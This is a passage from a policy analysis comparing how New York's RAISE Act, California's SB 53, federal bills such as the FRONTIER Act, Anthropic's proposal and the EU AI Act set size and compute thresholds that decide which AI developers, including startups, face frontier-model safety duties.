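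The $5 million condition could only matter for a company whose frontier models were all distilled. A developer that had trained one full-scale frontier model had already spent more than $100 million, so it met both conditions.

The March text also had a rule for newcomers. A company about to train a model that would make it a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol before it started training. The protocol could leave out the testing procedures.

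The legislature removed this rule, the yearly audit and the whistleblower section before it passed the bill in June. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit and the whistleblower section to the 2026 amendments, but the New York State Senate's June text contains neither. Under that text, a newcomer's main duties would have begun before deploying its first frontier model, rather than before training it.

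Fines became less sensitive to a developer's size. The March text capped them at 5% of the developer's total compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The June text replaced these caps with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. A developer that had spent $200 million on compute would have faced the same maximums under either version, but for one that had spent $100 million, the flat maximums were twice as high. The 2026 amendments cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

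Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In the part of her signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she calls the agreed changes "clarifications" and doesn't mention the size test. New York most likely switched to revenue to match California's law, since Cooley found that most of the amendments align the act with that law.

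Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to revenue as narrowing the group of large developers. This is true for laboratories that rely on investors' money. For example, a laboratory that has spent $300 million on frontier training runs and earns $40 million a year would have been a large developer under the June text but would now be a smaller one.

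The switch to revenue can also bring more companies under the law. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a single model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $84 million. The June text would not have covered the company, because the model cost less than $100 million, but under the amended act it is a large frontier developer.

### What New York lost with the distillation clause

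The June text defined distillation as supervised training that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to give a smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities. If the larger model was a full-scale frontier model and the smaller one cost more than $5 million in compute, the smaller one also counted as a frontier model, regardless of who had trained the larger model or how few operations the smaller one took to train.

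The clause would have mattered most for the cheaper models that large developers sell alongside their flagship ones. A large developer would have had to have a safety protocol and safeguards for a distilled model, and report the theft of its weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, a distilled model trained with 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, even if it can do nearly everything that the model it was distilled from can.

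California made a similar change. The July text of SB 53 covered each of a large developer's general-purpose models unless the developer explained why that model posed no material catastrophic risk. The September text left out every model below the compute threshold.

The clause would also have covered some well-funded followers. Suppose a laboratory distils two models from a competitor's frontier model, using 9 × 10^25 operations for each. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, each model costs about $63 million, and the $126 million total would have made the laboratory a large developer under the June text. The laboratory has no duties under the amended act because neither model reaches 10^26 operations.

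Low-budget developers were never covered, even before the amendment, because a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria, but meeting that criterion alone was not enough. A startup that distilled a single model for $6 million therefore had no duties.

The clause might have been hard to enforce. A regulator would have had to show that a developer had trained on another model's outputs and that the two models had similar capabilities, but the act set no test for similarity. Still, the clause was the only part of New York's law that accounted for capabilities a small model had gained from a larger one.

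### What revenue measures and what it misses

Revenue is much easier to check than training cost. New York's June text based compute cost on average published US cloud computing prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". A company with its own data centre would have had to estimate a price it never paid. The definition also covered only the final training run, so a laboratory that spent $90 million on that run and $200 million on earlier attempts would have stayed under the threshold.

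A company subject to a revenue test also knows its tier at the start of each year. This advantage is limited, because a developer can estimate the cost of a training run from its budget before the run starts.

Revenue tests also avoid the need to adjust for falling computing prices, which let developers do more computation before they reach a cost threshold. A $100 million threshold that initially equals about 1.4 × 10^26 operations would equal 2.9 × 10^26 once a dollar buys twice as much computing power.

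The main weakness of a revenue test is that a developer can build a powerful model long before it has sales, or without ever having any. A laboratory could raise $3 billion, spend $1 billion of it on training and use the resulting model only for its own research. SB 1047 and New York's June text counted training spending, and both would have treated the laboratory as a major developer once a single model passed their thresholds. Under the present laws, it stays in the lower tier as long as its revenue is $500 million or less. So does an independent laboratory that gives its models away as open weights, even if millions of people use them.

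Lawmakers could have avoided this by counting a frontier developer as large if it had either high revenue or high training costs. None of the drafts in the table used such a test. Training cost would still have been difficult to measure, but regulators would have needed to measure it only for developers with low revenue.

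## Which startups would the bills in Congress cover?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but its members are considering several proposals that sort developers by size. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, counts a developer as large only if both its AI spending and its revenue pass set thresholds, so a laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. A proposal from Anthropic uses the same two measures but requires a developer to pass only one threshold, so it would cover that laboratory if it spent enough.

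### The coverage tests

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment a discussion draft that nobody has yet formally introduced. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), measures size by revenue alone and counts a developer as large above $500 million, as the state laws do. Unlike those laws, it sets a minimum for the lower tier, so a company with revenue of $50 million or less is not a frontier developer, whatever models it has trained. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

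Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier models, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no minimum revenue for its lowest tier, so anyone who has started training a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Its two higher tiers each have a revenue condition and a spending condition.

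Anthropic, which would itself be subject to these rules, published its own proposal in June (Anthropic, 2026). It covers a company that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research and development is above $1 billion. It has no lower tier for companies below those thresholds.

Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft using the size thresholds from the June framework, so the draft's actual thresholds could differ.

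A narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Its coverage test combines training cost with revenue from the system itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Text | Model threshold | Company threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations | Large: revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
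| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 operations | Frontier developer: revenue over $50 million. Large: over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Total for the preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 operations | AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | One year |
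| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing | At least $500 million earned from the system | Preceding year |

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are totals over 36 months. Spread evenly, the large tier starts at about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the very large tier at about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. Anthropic's $1 billion spending threshold is yearly, so a company would have to spend three times as fast to reach it as to reach the bill's $1 billion threshold.

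The bill counts as AI spending the money paid or owed for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company's accounts treat it as an expense or an investment. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its training chips over several years. The definition doesn't list the cost of running a finished model for customers. Because it includes security and evaluation, a developer just below $1 billion could count as a large developer if it spent more on safety.

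Both House texts also add affiliates' revenue, and the FRONTIER Act adds their spending. But they define an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", while the state laws also count direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent company that owns a laboratory directly would not be an affiliate. This is probably a drafting mistake, because it would leave out the simplest kind of ownership.

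### Four developers compared

Suppose someone applies these tests on 1 January to four independent developers that are each exactly one year old, so their figures for the past calendar year are also their 36-month totals. Developers A, B and C have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Developer D has little money but trained a capable model with 3 × 10^24 operations. All their revenue comes from AI, and all the spending shown is on AI research and development.

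| Test | A: no revenue, spends $3 billion | B: $80 million revenue, spends $1.2 billion | C: $600 million revenue, spends $0.8 billion | D: small budget and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Smaller developer | Smaller developer | Large developer | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Frontier developer, but not large | Large developer | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Large developer | Lowest tier | Not covered |
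| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if one system earns at least $500 million | Not covered |

C has heavier duties than B under California's law, but the federal FRONTIER Act would reverse this. B would have the heavier duties under the bill because it spends a lot and has some sales. C has more than seven times B's revenue but hasn't yet spent $1 billion.

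C would leave the lowest tier early in its second year. It spends $0.8 billion a year, or about $67 million a month, so its total reaches $1 billion at the end of that March. Under the bill, every developer is rechecked on the first day of each month, so C would become large on 1 April.

D meets none of the tests and falls far short of most of them. Its model took about a thirtieth of the compute in the 10^26 threshold and less than a third of that in Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute in future and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capability. Until one was added, its framework would not apply to D.

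### "And" or "or"

A spends three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large developer and still isn't one, because the bill joins its conditions with "and" and A has no revenue. With "or", A's spending would be enough. Changing that word has different effects in the two proposals, because their revenue thresholds are so far apart:

| Thresholds | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
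| FRONTIER Act, large tier: $50 million revenue, $1 billion spending | B | A, B and C |
| Anthropic: $500 million revenue, $1 billion spending | None | A, B and C |

Changing only "and" to "or" in the FRONTIER Act would cover much smaller companies. A frontier developer with $60 million in revenue over three years and $150 million in spending would count as large because of its revenue alone. An "or" test needs a higher revenue threshold, such as the one in Anthropic's test.

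The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published with the bill describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". However, whether A falls in those tiers depends on its revenue. Any company that meets the spending condition has already found $1 billion to spend on AI, so the revenue condition exempts only well-funded developers with few or no sales and can't protect developers that are short of money. The summary doesn't explain why the well-funded developers should be exempt.

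In practice this gap is narrower than the one in the state laws, because $50 million over three years is little revenue for a laboratory of this kind. Suppose A starts selling access to its model and earns $10 million in January, $20 million in February and $25 million in March. Its total is $55 million, so it becomes a large developer on 1 April. If the bill has been in force for at least a year, A has 90 days to publish its framework, until 30 June. In California it would remain a smaller developer until the year after its annual revenue passed $500 million.

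A laboratory might pass $50 million in gross revenue without a product, because the bill doesn't define the term. If it includes interest, a laboratory with $1.5 billion of investors' money in the bank at 4% would earn $60 million a year. A laboratory that never sells anything and keeps little cash would stay in the lowest tier.

Anthropic had proposed counting spending well before it published this framework. Its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* was the source of SB 53's original $100 million revenue test, and also suggested a threshold of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The California committee used only the revenue figure.

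### What each tier of the FRONTIER Act would have to do

Each tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Make no knowingly false statements in the report. Obey emergency orders. |
| Large developer | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Have an independent compliance audit every year. Register and pay fees. |
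| Very large developer | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which assesses whether the safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months. |

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has kept to its own framework. That framework could be weak, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. An independent verification organization judges whether the safety measures are good enough, using the bill's standard that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verification applies only to very large developers, and none of the four developers in the example is close to that tier.

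The transparency report is much like the one in the state laws. It must also include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments the developer made under its framework. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it would probably have no results to include.

Otherwise the lowest tier is considerably stricter than the states' equivalent. The states don't fine smaller developers under their frontier laws, but the FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer and counts each day as a separate violation. If A reported an incident ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. The US attorney general could sue for the money, and so could any state attorney general who had joined the reporting system.

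The federal bill also requires developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours of the event, even if no one is hurt. The state laws require a report of either event only if someone is hurt. For a small developer, the theft of its weights may be the most likely serious incident.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to stop or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding each time. Disobeying an order could lead to a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. A 50-person laboratory whose only product is one model might struggle to survive a long suspension, whereas a large company would have other income.

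These emergency orders could not apply to D, whose model is not a frontier model. An order would extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. D could therefore continue even if it had independently distilled its model from the suspended one.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill says each threshold should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and it requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Such improvements make dangerous models cheaper to build, which is a reason to lower a threshold. If models like D's became dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the act. Anthropic's proposal would have a government agency review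 the criteria every year, and it doesn't limit changes to increases.

Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to publish test results and safety frameworks, report on risk every six months, protect their model weights and engage an outside evaluator. But it proposes fines that scale with global annual revenue, and a fine calculated only as a share of revenue would cost A nothing. A minimum fine, or one based on spending, would avoid this problem.

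### What preemption would change for a small developer

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, which suggests that existing duties would not survive despite the word "new". The June draft would have ended this preemption after three years, but the July bill sets no end date for it.

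Under the federal bill, developer A in the example would send its incident reports to one federal office instead of up to three state ones, but it would face federal fines and emergency orders. B would have to do far more than it does now. C would no longer need the frameworks that the states require of large developers, at least for the three months until it became a large developer under the bill.

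D has no duties under the state frontier laws or the federal bill, but the bill's preemption would still affect it. Section 9 of the bill defines "artificial intelligence developer" without any threshold, so the term includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state worried about small, capable models could therefore not require D to disclose its safety tests or report incidents, even though the federal bill wouldn't require this either. New York, for instance, could not bring back its distillation clause to impose those duties.

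At the state level, the bill would preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for those who use or deploy AI, laws that protect minors, and rules on a state's own purchases. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three preempted areas, so California's rules on retaliation would probably survive.

The June draft's preemption was broader because it applied to state laws on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected it to preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That would have freed some startups well below the frontier from this requirement. The July bill's preemption covers disclosures only when they relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably stay in force.

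Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June draft because it would turn the state laws' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 19 November, Trahan moved towards that view by releasing a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. Ten days later she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

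If the federal act set a floor, a developer would have to follow both the act and any stricter state law. C would have to keep the framework that SB 53 requires, even while it was in the federal act's lowest tier. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline. A state could probably write new rules for D, since the federal act has none for it.

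The floor would be hard to apply if officials had to compare whole laws. SB 53 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act for C but more lenient for B, and it sets no fines for A. If a court judged SB 53 weaker overall, C's framework duty could disappear with the rest of that law. Comparing the laws duty by duty would avoid this, but a small developer would then need legal advice to work out which parts of each law still applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective.

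The technology industry argues for a single national rule partly on the grounds that it would help small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. This argument is plausible for AI law in general but weaker for the three frontier laws, which have mostly the same wording and place only light duties on smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act would save a startup like B some duplicate paperwork but would require a yearly audit, a framework and registration.

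Anthropic says Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and then only for the specific functions they cover. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the bill kept the framework's thresholds and also preempted state duties for developers below them, some companies would have fewer duties than they do now. For example, a laboratory that has a model trained with 10^26 operations, $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending has to report incidents under the state laws, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it.

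### Executive Order 14365

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump has since tried to limit those laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list those it considered "onerous" (Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States with such laws would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

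The order does not exempt small developers from state laws, so a startup that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would be breaking California law. For a state law to stop applying, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court to block it, or the state would have to change it. Colorado changed its broader AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

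At the White House in September 2026, Trump also obtained a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it commits only the six large companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. This favours a federal floor, which states could exceed, over a ceiling, which they could not. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He joins the House leadership in January.

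Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By the start of December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. According to the report, her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

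These last duties could matter to a laboratory like A, which might use its model only for its own research. That depends on whether they would apply to every frontier developer or only to the upper tiers. Neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mentions any change to the bill's size thresholds, so the "and" may remain in the bill.

In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a broad bill in March that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for stricter legislation. It includes risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams' article on the outline, doesn't mention any exemption for smaller companies.

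Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Trump remains president. Democrats don't have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. For now, the state laws are the only American frontier rules that apply to A, B and C.

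## When does a startup's model fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules?

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for model developers to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in that class. The classification doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, spending or headcount, so no company is exempt for being small, although size does affect fines and some procedures.

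The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws. If chip prices have kept falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run at the EU threshold should now cost roughly half their 2024 estimate of $7 million. A startup can therefore face all of the EU's duties while the US state laws don't cover it.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission found this definition too vague for developers to apply easily, so its July 2025 guidelines add an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. Models with about a billion parameters typically take that much compute to train.

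The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it took fewer than 10^23. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A developer becomes a "provider", the Act's term for whoever has the duties, when it places the model on the EU market. It does this by supplying the model there commercially, whether for payment or free, wherever the company is based. Offering a download or a chatbot counts, as does internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that used its model only for its own research would probably have no duties.

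Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU also need a representative there.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 training operations or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the Act's rules on these models. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they allocate chips well in advance. A startup that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations should therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate, possibly before any training begins.

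The notice itself is short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the company calculated it.

A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting training compute, even after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model. If a startup spends 9 × 10^24 operations on a model and later adds 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and it has to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the company. The duties apply from the day the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out later.

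### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission wants arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

A provider's most promising argument against systemic-risk classification is that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if it has not finished training the model. The Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's design and data, and it also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

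The Commission's bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls further behind over time, and its developer has a better case that it lacks those capabilities. But a startup may find this awkward to argue if it is telling customers and investors that its model rivals the best.

A provider can't get its model exempted from the systemic-risk rules by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce, so safeguards count only towards meeting the provider's duties.

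Making the argument doesn't suspend the duties either. The provider must comply until the Commission says it has accepted the argument, and the guidelines set no deadline for that decision. A startup would therefore have to build much of its safety programme while it waits. Acceptance is also provisional, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later designate the model on other grounds.

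### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* sets out the criteria:

- the number of parameters
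- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
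- the number of registered end-users

None of the EU's criteria for systemic risk measures the developer's size. A startup with a small but popular model could reach 10,000 business users without coming near the compute threshold, although that reach alone wouldn't be enough to bring the model under the rules. For models that run AI agents, the European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

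Designation lets the European Commission impose the systemic-risk duties on a general-purpose model without new legislation, a power that the American laws don't provide. Developer D in the earlier comparison, which trained a capable model with 3 × 10^24 operations, has no duties under the state frontier laws or the FRONTIER Act. In the EU, its model already counts as general-purpose, and the Commission could designate it. The same applies to a startup that distils a competitor's model, since the compute used for the parent model doesn't count.

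The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The power is useful only if officials find such models. To do so, they would need evidence of capabilities that a developer below the threshold has no duty to volunteer. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed systemic-risk criteria among the matters to set aside that year.

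### When a startup takes on another company's model

Most startups that adapt a model don't become its provider. The European Commission treats a startup as the provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a change of this size could alter the model's risks in ways the original developer couldn't foresee.

If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the startup must notify the Commission and take on the full duties. If the startup can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

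| Original model | Startup's modification | Share of original | Result for the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^23 | About 1% | Not a provider |
| 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 5 × 10^24 | Unknown | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 83% | Provider, probably with systemic risk |
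| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | Apparently not a provider |

The modification in the second row would cost about $11 million at Heim and Koessler's price, far more than ordinary fine-tuning. The third row shows why a startup should ask the original developer for its compute figure. If that figure were 4.5 × 10^25 operations, the startup's 5 × 10^24 would be only 11% of it, and the startup would not be a provider.

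In the last two rows, the original model is below 10^25, but the combined compute is 1.1 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights should include the compute that went into them, so the startup in the fourth row should count the full 1.1 × 10^25. The startup in the last row has produced a model with the same total, but it appears to have no duties because its own share of the compute is too small. The original developer didn't make the change, so perhaps nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission calls its test indicative and could decide differently in a real case.

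The Commission says that control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. A startup that fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service never holds the weights.

A startup can become the provider of a model that someone else trained, even without modifying it. If the original developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, and a startup builds that model into a product it sells there, the guidelines treat the startup as the model's provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the startup would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

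### Why the open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

Developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because releasing the weights doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on.

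To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that allows only research, or that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The developer cannot charge for the model, but it can sell optional support or premium versions as long as the free model remains usable.

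The exemption for open models ends when a model has systemic risk. The exemption is justified partly because an open model is already transparent, which makes separate documentation less necessary. But openness doesn't replace a risk assessment, and it makes recalls less effective. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but the provider can't recall copies that other people have saved. The case for lighter rules is therefore weakest for the most capable open models, whatever the size of the provider.

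The threshold affects startups that release their models openly to compete with larger companies. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, the startup loses its paperwork exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties.

### What the provider must do

Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** It must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing to find ways of making it misbehave.
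- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the hardware that holds it.

The risks include incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, loss of human control over models, and damage to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A startup has to keep assessing these risks for as long as its model is in use, not only at release.

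These duties go well beyond what US state laws require of a smaller developer, which can comply without testing its model for danger. The EU's incident rule is also broader than the states' rules because the European Commission counts a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

A provider can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that companies will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. A company behind the frontier may therefore be able to use simpler methods, but it first needs good evidence that its model is safe. A company that doesn't sign the Code must explain how its own measures meet the Act, and the Commission warns that such companies may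 face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing is probably easier for a laboratory with few compliance staff.

### Deadlines and enforcement

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for newly released models. The Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and issue fines. |
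| 2 August 2027 | Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply. |

Providers of the older models don't have to retrain them if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify what they can't fix.

In the guidelines' one concession to newcomers, the Commission promised "particular consideration" for companies that had not placed a model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, so that they could release one on time. This applied to the adjustment period and depended on a company's experience, not its size, so a large carmaker training its first frontier model could have qualified, while Google would not have.

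The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the office. The office therefore appears to be enforcing the basic duties well beyond the few largest developers already.

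It is not publicly clear which companies have notified the Commission of a model above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but there was no confirmed public list by early December 2026. The Commission also hasn't named the recipients of its safety requests. According to Mondaq, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

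### Where Mistral stands

The French company Mistral is the most prominent European developer near the threshold. On its *Mistral Large 3.0* page, Mistral classifies its flagship, released on 2 December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" but doesn't mention systemic risk or give a compute figure.

Mistral has published enough for a rough estimate. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the model's technical card, says that the company trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips and that it uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters at a time. An H200 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, 3,000 chips perform about 10^23 operations a day:

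3,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The chips would reach 10^25 floating-point operations in about 98 days. At 60% of peak speed they would take 65 days, and at 20% about 195. Training in 8-bit format, which the chips process about twice as fast, could roughly halve these times.

The other method also puts Large 3 close to the threshold. With 41 billion active parameters, the model would cross it at about 41 trillion training tokens. The Commission's guidelines mention two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training Large 3 on that many tokens would take 8.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about 11% below the threshold.

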